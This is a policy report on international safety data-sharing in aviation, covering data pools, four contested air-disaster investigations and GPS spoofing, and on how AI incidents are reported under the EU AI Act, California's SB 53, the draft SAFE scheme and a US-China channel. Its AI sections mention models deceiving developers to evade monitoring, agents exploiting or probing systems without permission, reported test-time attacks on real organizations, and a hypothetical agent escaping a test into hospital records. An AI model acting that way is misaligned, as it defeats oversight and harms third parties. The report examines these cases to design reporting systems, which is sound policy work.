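AP-SHARE began in September 2017 as a three-year trial based on ASIAS. MITRE analysed the data, and Flight Safety Foundation developed the rules. According to ICAO's *Update on the AP-SHARE Demonstration Project and the Way Forward* (2020), it grew to five member states (China, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and Singapore) and 18 industry partners. It cost $300,000 a year and carried out one study at a time. The first examined the risk of mid-air collisions, and the second unstable approaches at one airport in each member state. The pandemic interrupted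 a third study, on abandoned landings. In an early 2020 survey, all the members who responded wanted to continue after the trial. By December 2020, the members expected the pandemic to delay the end of the trial by half a year, to mid-2021.

In 2024 Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand agreed to pool reports from their mandatory reporting systems, and the initiative is now producing results. Sri Lanka and Viet Nam joined on 8 September 2026. The reports are de-identified, meaning they do not directly identify flights, staff or companies, and participants may use the data only to improve safety.

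By September 2026 the first five states had shared more than 13,000 reports dating back to January 2023. According to CAAS's *Sri Lanka and Viet Nam Join Regional Aviation Safety Data and Information* (2026), an announcement by Singapore's regulator, over 80 per cent of these reports were about bird strikes and wildlife sightings. That leaves only about 2,600 reports, at most, about anything else in more than three years. Bird strikes and wildlife sightings are also among the least sensitive events a state could share, because they are unlikely to lead to prosecution.

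Still, the pool has already revealed a problem that one state could not see in its own data. The five governments described it in the DGCA Conference's *Enhancing Aviation Safety Through Regional Data Sharing* (2026), a paper for the region's aviation chiefs. Aircraft were setting off an unusual number of ground-proximity warnings near one airport, but the state responsible had not noticed because its own airlines did not fly the aircraft type involved in most of the alerts. The state has since updated the official information that pilots use for that airport.

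Many such warnings across the region were brief, some lasting only about a second, and crews typically resolved them without abandoning the landing. The governments worry that pilots may become slower to react to a real warning, and they have asked the manufacturer to help explain the alerts.

The average rate of runway incursions in the participating states rose from 6.2 per 100,000 aircraft movements in 2024 to 11.3 in 2025. The governments do not yet know whether incursions increased, reporting improved or both. They also found that they defined some measures and calculated rates differently. Working out common definitions has prompted them to improve their national systems, a benefit that does not depend on how much data they share.

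### Who shares little

ASIAS once hoped to have at least 50 domestic and international airlines within a few years, but its membership list has only one international member. It shares selected results with foreign safety groups instead. Under a 2012 agreement, it gave governments and companies in Latin America and the Caribbean quarterly figures on American airlines' flights into 22 of the region's airports. The recipients could use the figures to check whether their safety measures were working, and American crews benefited from any improvement. The figures combined data from several airlines, so no airline had to reveal its own.

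ICAO's *Regional Data Management Guidance Document* includes a 2025 survey, mostly about air traffic data, in which Asian governments gave some of the reasons they are reluctance to share more. They mentioned unclear rules on use and storage, the risk of misuse and incompatible formats. Singapore said that countries exchanged performance measures but not the underlying data, because their data laws differed. Hong Kong pointed out that an organization may lose control of data after sharing them. One exception in the survey is Indonesia, which sends Australia samples of the position data that aircraft broadcast. Australian analysts use them only to check the accuracy of aircraft altimeters, and the data reveal little about how well anyone did their job.

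China's past membership of AP-SHARE, in which an American organisation analysed the data, shows that it was willing to join a safety pool with American involvement. But the project's 2020 update does not specify what China contributed and names no Chinese airline among the partners it lists, so it is unclear how much China was prepared to reveal. China has not joined the seven-state pool. It also exchanges figures with its neighbours on how well flights keep to their assigned take-off times, but these matter more for managing traffic than for understanding errors.

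Less is known about Russia. As a party to the Chicago Convention, it has the same duty as other states to send accident data to ICAO. NASA's list of systems modelled on ASRS includes none in Russia, though Russia could have a confidential system that developed independently. Sanctions may limit its participation in data pools. The 2020 plan for a permanent AP-SHARE would have restricted full membership to organizations that could collaborate "without any international sanctions". Such a rule would probably now exclude many Russian airlines and agencies from full membership, because of the sanctions imposed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

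## What happens when the states in an air disaster distrust each other?

A government can stay out of a data pool with neighbours it distrusts, but it cannot as easily avoid dealing with them after an air disaster, because the aircraft may come from one country and the passengers from several others, and a rival's military may have recorded the radio traffic. The state that has the flight recorders may also have caused the crash. In three of the four cases below, air defence forces fired on an airliner, and in the fourth, somebody in the cockpit appears to have shut off the fuel.

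### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near Sakhalin, an island north of Japan, killing all 269 people aboard. The airliner, flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, had drifted far off course and crossed Soviet territory twice. Soviet commanders mistook it for an American reconnaissance aircraft.

American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the Soviet pilots' radio calls, and the US Secretary of State announced the shootdown the same day. The Soviet government said an intruder had ignored its fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It admitted the attack on 6 September, the day the United States played the recordings at the UN Security Council.

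Soviet divers spent two months salvaging the recorders and fragments of the aircraft from the seabed, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data* dates the discovery of a recorder to 20 October 1983. Moscow denied for years that it had found any. ICAO had opened a fact-finding inquiry, but the KGB chairman told the Politburo that it had no right to do so. Without the recorders, ICAO's investigators could only test possible explanations in a simulator. Two fitted the known facts: the crew had flown a constant compass heading after leaving Anchorage, or had entered a wrong starting position into the navigation system.

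The South China Morning Post traces the recorders' reappearance to a memo that officials working for Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, found in early 1992. That October Yeltsin gave documents to Korean and American delegations and, The Moscow Times reported, regretted "that our country did not tell the truth about what happened". Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript of the final radio calls instead of the recorder. Russia then gave South Korea the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the cockpit tape, but kept the original tapes.

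On 18 December 1992 the ICAO Council decided to complete the inquiry it had begun in 1983, and ICAO asked all the parties for their evidence. On 8 January 1993 Russian representatives handed over the original tapes in Paris. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, read them, and by agreement its experts worked under ICAO's authority.

The former adversaries then contributed evidence they had long withheld. ICAO's team visited the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia within about two weeks, and met three of the divers. Russia supplied a radar map, 93 photographs of wreckage and belongings, and an underwater video from 1983, according to ICAO (1993). The United States supplied the National Security Agency's transcript of the Soviet pilots' transmissions. Russia and the United States were also among the six governments that contributed money or services. The flight data settled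 the question the simulator had left open by showing that the autopilot had held a constant heading for more than five hours. The crew had not noticed that the autopilot was not following the navigation system.

The intercepted radio calls forced the Soviet Union to admit the shootdown within a week, but no outside evidence or pressure made it give up the recorders. That happened only after the Soviet state fell and its successor wanted better relations with Seoul and Washington. Yeltsin had begun to release documents before the ICAO Council asked for the tapes, so the request alone cannot explain the handover. But ICAO helped by giving Russia a way to hand over the tapes to a body that was neither American nor Korean, and by finding a laboratory whose results all the parties could use.

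### The North Pacific agreement

The governments involved had acted to prevent another such shootdown long before they knew what was on the tapes. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Air Traffic Control* (1986), which took effect on 8 October 1985, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific. The *Agreement among Anchorage Area Control Center Tokyo Area Control Center* (1986), which also includes the Soviet centre, Khabarovsk, sets out the details. Officials concluded it in Washington on 19 November 1985, and it took effect the following January.

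The three centres could now contact one another about a civil aircraft that was lost, in distress or heading for Soviet airspace. In 1983, a Soviet controller watching an unknown aircraft had no such link to Tokyo or Anchorage to ask whether an airliner was off course.

The Soviet Union signed the agreement while it was still hiding the recorders. The agreement did not require it to admit anything about 1983 or to describe its air defences. Its controllers had to exchange only simple facts about particular civil flights. The loss of Flight 007 had badly damaged the Soviet Union's reputation, so it stood to gain from accurate answers. But the link could save an airliner only if air defence commanders consulted the controllers before they fired.

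The arrangement expanded in February 1990, when the two superpowers agreed to connect the centres at Anadyr, in the far east of Russia, and Anchorage. Air Navigation Without Borders, a Russian website on the history of air traffic control, records that they signed this agreement together with a memorandum on new routes across the Arctic. By then the link also served a commercial purpose, because airlines could use those routes only if controllers on both sides could hand over flights to each other.

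### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but left its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, an air defence unit of its Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Most of the passengers were travelling on to Canada.

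Iran led the investigation because the crash happened on its territory, and it had the wreckage, the recorders and the missile unit's records. For three days its officials blamed a technical fault. On 9 January the Canadian prime minister said that intelligence from several sources pointed to an Iranian missile, and news organizations published a bystander's video of a missile hitting an aircraft. Ukrainian investigators had also arrived in Tehran. Iran admitted on 11 January that its forces had shot the airliner down by mistake.

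Annex 13 requires the lead state to have the flight recorders read without delay, but this took six months. On the day of the crash, Iran's head of civil aviation ruled out giving them to Boeing or the Americans. Iran lacked the means to read such badly damaged recorders and asked other countries for equipment to do the work at home. Canada and Ukraine pressed Iran to send the recorders to a laboratory abroad. Iran agreed in March, but the pandemic delayed the work further. The BEA read the recorders in Paris in July 2020, with Canadian and Ukrainian investigators present. The cockpit recording continued for 19 seconds after the first missile exploded and ended before the second reached the aircraft.

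Canada and Ukraine most wanted to know why the unit had fired, who had allowed it to and why Iran had not closed its airspace. No cockpit recorder could show any of that, however good the French laboratory's work was. In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran said that the unit had misaligned its radar and its operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain the underlying causes. Canadian ministers called it incomplete and short of evidence, and Ukraine's foreign minister dismissed it as an attempt to hide the truth.

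Formal rights in the investigation made less difference than one might expect. Canada had lost many citizens and residents but was entitled to only limited access. Ukraine had much stronger rights because the aircraft was Ukrainian, including the right to appoint an accredited representative, but it did not get satisfactory answers about the missile unit either. A Canadian forensic team worked separately, using intelligence and public sources. In June 2021 it reported that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, and held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the decisions that led to the shootdown.

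Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took a complaint against Iran to the ICAO Council in January 2024. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, more than five years after the crash, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the next month. Under the 2026 guidance to Annex 13 described earlier, a state with such a conflict of interest could delegate its investigation, but Iran would still have had to choose to do so.

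### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 from Baku was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, when something struck it. The crew flew the crippled aircraft across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. If it had crashed near Grozny, Russia would have held the wreckage and led the investigation. Instead, the recorders, the damaged tail and the 29 survivors were in Kazakhstan.

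Russia first blamed the crash on a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). The pilot had also suspected birds at first, but Meduza (2025) quotes a later message in which he reported a strong impact and relayed a flight attendant's account that the rear seats had exploded.

ICAO called for an independent investigation that included all the affected states. Azerbaijan's president refused to let the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates accidents in several former Soviet states, lead it. Kazakhstan kept control of the investigation and sent the flight recorders to Brazil, where Embraer had built the aircraft. Brazilian air force investigators read them within about two weeks of the crash. Representatives of Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil joined the investigating commission, and ICAO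 sent an observer, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency.

Kazakhstan published a preliminary report in early February 2025. JAMnews' *Crashed AZAL plane was fully operational prior to Grozny* quotes its description of holes and dents in the tail, the left engine and the left wing, some of them regular rectangles. The investigators also found foreign metal objects in the aircraft. Russia's aviation agency replied the next day that the report contained no conclusion about the cause. That was true, but a bird strike was unlikely to have caused the damage the report described.

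In July 2025 the Azerbaijani news outlet Minval published audio and an anonymous letter that it presented as proof that the Russian military had ordered the strike. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) treats this as a claim rather than an established fact. Vladimir Putin had apologized in December 2024 that the incident happened in Russian airspace, but he did not accept responsibility. In October 2025 he told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles, fired during a Ukrainian drone attack, had exploded a few metres from the aircraft.

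Two months later, Kazakhstan's interim report was more cautious than Putin had been. The damage "was presumably caused by the impact of warhead elements", but the investigators could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. They may have lacked physical proof. Kazakhstan also depends on Russia for trade and transit, so it had reason to avoid blaming Russia, though nothing shows that this affected the finding.

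In March 2026, APA's *Investigation into AZAL plane crash in Aktau enters final stage* reported that Kazakhstan had received the last technical examinations, including those from the makers of the navigation equipment. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* reported that the final conclusions were expected within months. Deputy Prime Minister Kanat Bozumbayev promised a step-by-step account of when the aircraft was hit and why it crashed, according to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*. He also said that Kazakh prosecutors were waiting for Russia.

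Less than a month after Kazakhstan announced the final stage, Russia and Azerbaijan settled their dispute. *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Crash* (Petrova, 2026) describes a joint statement by the two foreign ministries in April. In June a Russian deputy foreign minister confirmed that the two countries had resolved the compensation issue. *Moscow and Baku Close the Subject of the AZAL Crash* (Vesti.UZ, 2026), which reported his remarks, attributes the crash to accidental fire by an air defence system. The two governments have agreed on a cause and on payment, but other airlines still need to know more, such as how the aircraft came to be over Grozny during a drone attack and when controllers knew of the danger.

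### China Eastern Flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet into a mountainside, killing all 132 people aboard. Nobody had shot at the aircraft, and China led the investigation of a Chinese airline's crash on its soil. American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the plane. China sent both recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, and AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S* (2022) reported the arrival of the voice recorder two weeks after the crash.

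That April, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) published a summary of its preliminary report, which found the crew qualified and rested and gave no cause. A month later, The Wall Street Journal reported American officials' preliminary view that somebody in the cockpit had deliberately flown the aircraft into its dive. Annex 13's consent rule is meant to prevent such leaks. The CAAC responded that the American investigators had assured it they had released nothing to the media (Whitley, 2022). Hall later recalled that the CAAC also complained that speculation had "gravely misled the public".

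The Chinese agency's statement on the second anniversary of the 2022 China Eastern crash again reported no faults in the aircraft, crew or weather, according to Luo (2024), in *Investigation into deadly crash finds no anomalies*. The agency has published no update since, according to Regan, in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*. China therefore did not issue the anniversary statements due under Annex 13 in 2025 and 2026.

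Final reports are often late. Shao Quan, an aviation academic, told the Chinese outlet Kankanews that over the previous three decades investigators had published only a quarter of final reports on commercial accidents within a year. But Shao also described a Chinese rule that investigators must publish within twelve months "except where the law bars disclosure". Annex 13 has no such exception for final reports.

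In 2025 the CAAC used national law to refuse a request for details of the investigation made under China's disclosure regulations. Aviation A2Z quotes the notice, which warned that release could "endanger national security and social stability". Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) notes that the Chinese authorities have reportedly also given national security as the reason for withholding the final report, but the CAAC did not answer Insurance Journal's questions.

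The American investigator Sathya Silva emailed Lin Hang, who ran the CAAC's accident investigation division, the day before the NTSB's two years of confidentiality under American law ended. The email is in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, a collection of the NTSB's correspondence. Silva reminded Lin of the two-year limit, and that the United States had notified ICAO of its departure from the consent rules. She wrote that the flight data would be the most sensitive records anyone could request once the limit passed. She said the investigators would prefer China to publish the data in its final report, and asked how soon that would be. Lin thanked her and asked for a video meeting.

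China then had two more years to publish first. In early May 2026, the NTSB released its data in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, a post on an aviation blog, reports that the NTSB released 1,959 of the 2,818 pages it found, and that an anonymous Chinese citizen made the request.

The NTSB's laboratory report, finished in July 2022, shows that the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising. The engines slowed, and the flight data recorder stopped at about 26,000 feet when the generators lost power. A pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the violent control movements showed an intentional act. They might also mean that two people were fighting over the controls.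 Another analyst, Tony Stanton, told CNN that the data fitted a deliberate shutdown far better than a mechanical failure, but did not prove who moved the switches or why.

The cockpit voice recorder had a battery, so it kept running. American engineers recovered all four audio channels and sent them to the CAAC without keeping a copy. NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* explains that federal law forbids the agency from releasing the audio but allows it to release a transcript. Without a copy, the NTSB cannot write one, so China alone can decide whether the public learns what the crew said.

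### What led to disclosure

| Flight | Who held the recorders | Who read them | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Soviet Union, then Russia | France, for ICAO, in 1993 | Radio intercepts for the shootdown; a new government for the recorders |
| Ukraine International 752 | Iran | France, in July 2020 | Video and intelligence for the shootdown; months of foreign pressure for the recorders |
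| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Kazakhstan | Brazil, in January 2025 | Wreckage outside Russia, then talks between the two presidents |
| China Eastern 5735 | China | United States, by July 2022 | American disclosure law |

Outside evidence produced the fastest admissions. The Soviet Union and Iran each admitted a shootdown within days, once other governments had shown that they knew about it. The evidence did not make either government more open about its military's decisions. A government that can no longer deny a shootdown may still be able to hide why it happened, which matters more for preventing another.

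Laboratories abroad made the readings credible, and no government in these cases seriously disputed what was on the recorders. But a laboratory cannot read a recorder until someone delivers it. The recordings from Flight 007 took nine years to reach France, and those from Flight 752 took six months. A neutral reading also does not guarantee publication. The American laboratory finished its report on Flight 5735 in about three months, but the report was not made public for almost four more years.

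The right to take part in an investigation led to disclosure in one case, though in an unusual way. The United States obtained a copy of China's flight data because an American company had built the aircraft, and a U.S. law then required the data's release despite China's wish for secrecy. Ukraine had similar rights in the Tehran case, but they did not extend to the missile unit. Russia's place on the Kazakh commission let it observe an investigation into its own forces but did not prevent the findings about the warhead.

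The American release may also make other governments more reluctant to share recorders with the United States, though nobody can yet measure by how much. China sent its recorders to Washington even though the United States had already notified ICAO that it would not keep such material secret indefinitely. Another government might now choose a laboratory in a country without such a disclosure law, or might deliver the recorders and ask for every copy back, as happened with the cockpit audio.

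### Interference with satellite navigation

After the loss of Flight 007, President Reagan promised civil aircraft access to the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the American military was then building, so that other crews would not stray off course. Airliners now rely on satellite navigation, and armed forces interfere with it, often to defend against drones. They may jam the faint satellite signals with noise, or "spoof" them by sending false signals that make an aircraft miscalculate its position.

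Pilots usually notice jamming because the equipment loses the aircraft's position, but spoofing can be harder to detect. A false position can make the ground-proximity system compare the aircraft's height with the wrong terrain and warn the crew to climb when the ground is not dangerously close. As with the brief alerts that worried Asian governments, repeated false warnings may make crews slower to react to a real one.

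The crew of Flight 8243 reported losing GPS as they neared Grozny, before anything hit the aircraft. Losing GPS made the approach harder while the air defences were active, but it did not bring the aircraft down. In its preliminary report, Kazakhstan advised authorities and airlines to assess the risk of flying where crews had recorded losing GPS, according to Meduza.

IATA's pool of flight data, which is recorded rather than reported by pilots, showed a 220 per cent increase in losses of GPS signal between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and others in flight operations, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August.

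Crews have little reason to fear punishment for reporting interference, because they are not confessing to anything. A state can also detect interference without its rival's cooperation, since aircraft broadcast a measure of how accurate their own position is, and anyone with enough receivers can map where that accuracy deteriorates. Governments around the Baltic have traced much of the interference there to Russian territory. The interference is hard to stop because the military responsible already knows about it and considers it worthwhile.

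ICAO has responded mostly with statements. In March 2025 it joined the UN agencies for telecommunications and shipping in urging states to protect satellite navigation from interference. In October its Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea by name for interference that breached the Chicago Convention. ICAO could not switch off transmitters in either country, and international radio rules leave governments wide freedom over military equipment.

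Crews' reports are more useful to dispatchers and other crews. A dispatcher who knows that aircraft lost GPS over the Black Sea that morning can plan a route with good coverage from ground beacons, and the next crew can decide before take-off what to do if their displayed position suddenly jumps.

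## Who reports AI incidents to whom today?

No international body does for AI what ICAO does for aviation. A company whose system causes harm may have to report it to several authorities that define incidents differently, or it may not have to report it to anyone.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries for possible lessons for AI. They define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. The laws described below are narrower, and each has its own definition. Wei and Heim also found that a single system rarely succeeds both at helping people learn from mistakes and at holding somebody responsible for them, because the prospect of a fine deters the reports that learning depends on. Aviation eased this conflict in 1976 by sending pilots' reports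 to NASA instead of the FAA. Mandatory AI reports go to governments that have made no promise of leniency comparable to aviation's.

### Regulators

In July 2025 only China and the European Union had reporting duties for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that people use for many tasks. China's 2023 rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems. They focus more on what a model writes than on what an AI agent does on other people's computers. California followed with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

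The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must report "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines for Article 55 reports.

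| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What the company must report | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A "serious incident", defined in the same way | A "critical safety incident", of which the law lists four kinds |
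| Deadline once the company knows | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | The state's public records law does not apply to the reports; anonymized yearly summaries begin in 2027 |

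The EU's definition covers only events that lead to harm, so it leaves out near misses. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident also require harm. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

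The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This is the closest either law comes to requiring reports of near misses, but it would probably not cover an agent that entered a hospital's network by mistake and left without doing damage.

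Incident reporting is also weak for models that a company is still testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but did not. SB 53 is clearer because it covers a developer's internal use of a model and requires the report to state whether the incident involved such use.

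Neither law rewards a company for reporting. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and a report could reveal a violation. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, but reporting does not protect it from a lawsuit over the incident.

California's Office of Emergency Services cannot impose that penalty itself, because only the state's attorney general can seek it in court. In this respect, the office somewhat resembles NASA in the aviation system. But NASA returns the reporter's name and destroys the original report, while the office may pass a developer's report to other state agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

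SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation by their employer if they tell the authorities about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. These protections help people who want to report their company, but they offer little to an engineer who wants to admit having set up a test badly. ASRS collects that kind of admission from pilots.

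### Industry bodies and researchers

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an attempt to build something closer to ASRS. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft proposal on 4 August. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. They want companies to share incidents and near misses confidentially, and they want an independently governed body to look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

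According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report three kinds of incident:

- an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization;
- an AI system breaches confidential information; or
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

None of these requires injury or damage, so SAFE would cover far more than the European and Californian laws. Members would also report certain near misses. A company would not be excused from reporting because its agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, since under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

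Under the draft, a member would tell the affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and provide an update on its corrections within 90 days. It would also have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, actions and permissions.

Both the Linux Foundation and Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, cite ASRS as a model, but neither describes it accurately. The Linux Foundation's announcement presents it as a system for analysing flight accidents, but ASRS excludes accidents. Boitano compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder, but NASA's analysts work from what people write and tell them. Flight recorders and the idea of a factual report within 30 days both belong to accident investigation.

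SAFE would therefore combine the confidentiality of ASRS with the detailed evidence of an accident investigation. This would be difficult because a SAFE member, unlike NASA, would keep a full record of what happened, and anyone suing the company would want to see it.

The draft contains no formal safe harbour, a legal promise that a company will not suffer for what it discloses. The alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But most threat information describes what an attacker did to a company or its customers, whereas a SAFE report could describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else, which is much more awkward to admit.

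Government agencies could join SAFE as "non-controlling observers". The FAA has a similar role on the committee that advises ASRS, but its own regulations also bar it from using the reports for enforcement. No government has made a similar promise to SAFE's members. Before filing a confidential report, a company would want to know whether an observer from its own regulator could read it.

The August 2026 draft is a request for comments, so its deadlines are not binding. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* connects the draft's timing to OpenAI and Anthropic discovering that their models had attacked real organizations during tests.

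The largest AI developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a US government workshop in May. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also advises against sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger a legal duty to report, presumably because companies would then share less.

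People outside AI companies have had trouble finding anyone to report to. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. It is a website where anyone can describe a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system, using a form with six compulsory fields and up to 30 optional ones. FLARE-AI is mainly meant to send one report to every developer, security agency and public database that needs it, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen companies now could spend a day or more filling in their separate forms. At its launch FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports directly.

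Some reports go to public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and screens them. Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that companies and governments have not committed to supporting them.

### Washington and Beijing

None of these arrangements requires anyone to warn a foreign government. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel that could carry such warnings between them, but they have published very little about how it would work.

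American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a day later Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the discussion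 had not covered US controls on chip exports.

Xi visited Washington that week, and both governments then announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements. The White House announced on 25 September that the countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next day, has almost the same sentence but refers to "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

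The difference between "SI" and "AI" could give a reluctant official an excuse not to report serious damage caused by a Chinese AI system that nobody would call superintelligent, though the wording may be only a matter of taste. The phrase "communication channel" is also weaker than the "notification mechanism" that Bessent had proposed five days earlier, because it gives the two sides a way to talk if they choose to but doesn't suggest that they will tell each other about certain events.

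The agreement did not mean that the channel was ready to use. On 3 October, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still treated it as something the United States was going to propose. Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists what he expected from the dialogue:

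- an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before their release;
- an exchange of practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology; and
- a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

He was describing American expectations. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list the same areas of work. As of 17 November, the two governments had not published who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Their summit statements also contain no rule on whether the recipient may publish an alert or use it against the company involved. By contrast, the agreement that followed the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 named the three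 air traffic control centres that would contact one another and the kinds of flight they would discuss.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

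A government can send an alert only about an incident it knows about. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test, gets into a Chengdu hospital's records system and reads some files. Nobody is hurt, so SB 53 probably does not require the company to report the incident. Even if the company reported it to California, the state could choose not to tell the federal government. Officials in Washington might therefore not know about the incident and be unable to send an alert through the channel.

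If the company told them voluntarily, they would still have to decide whether reading a few files was "serious" and whether it affected national security. Meanwhile, the hospital's security staff might discover that somebody using American computers had broken in. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

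### Two breaches in 2026

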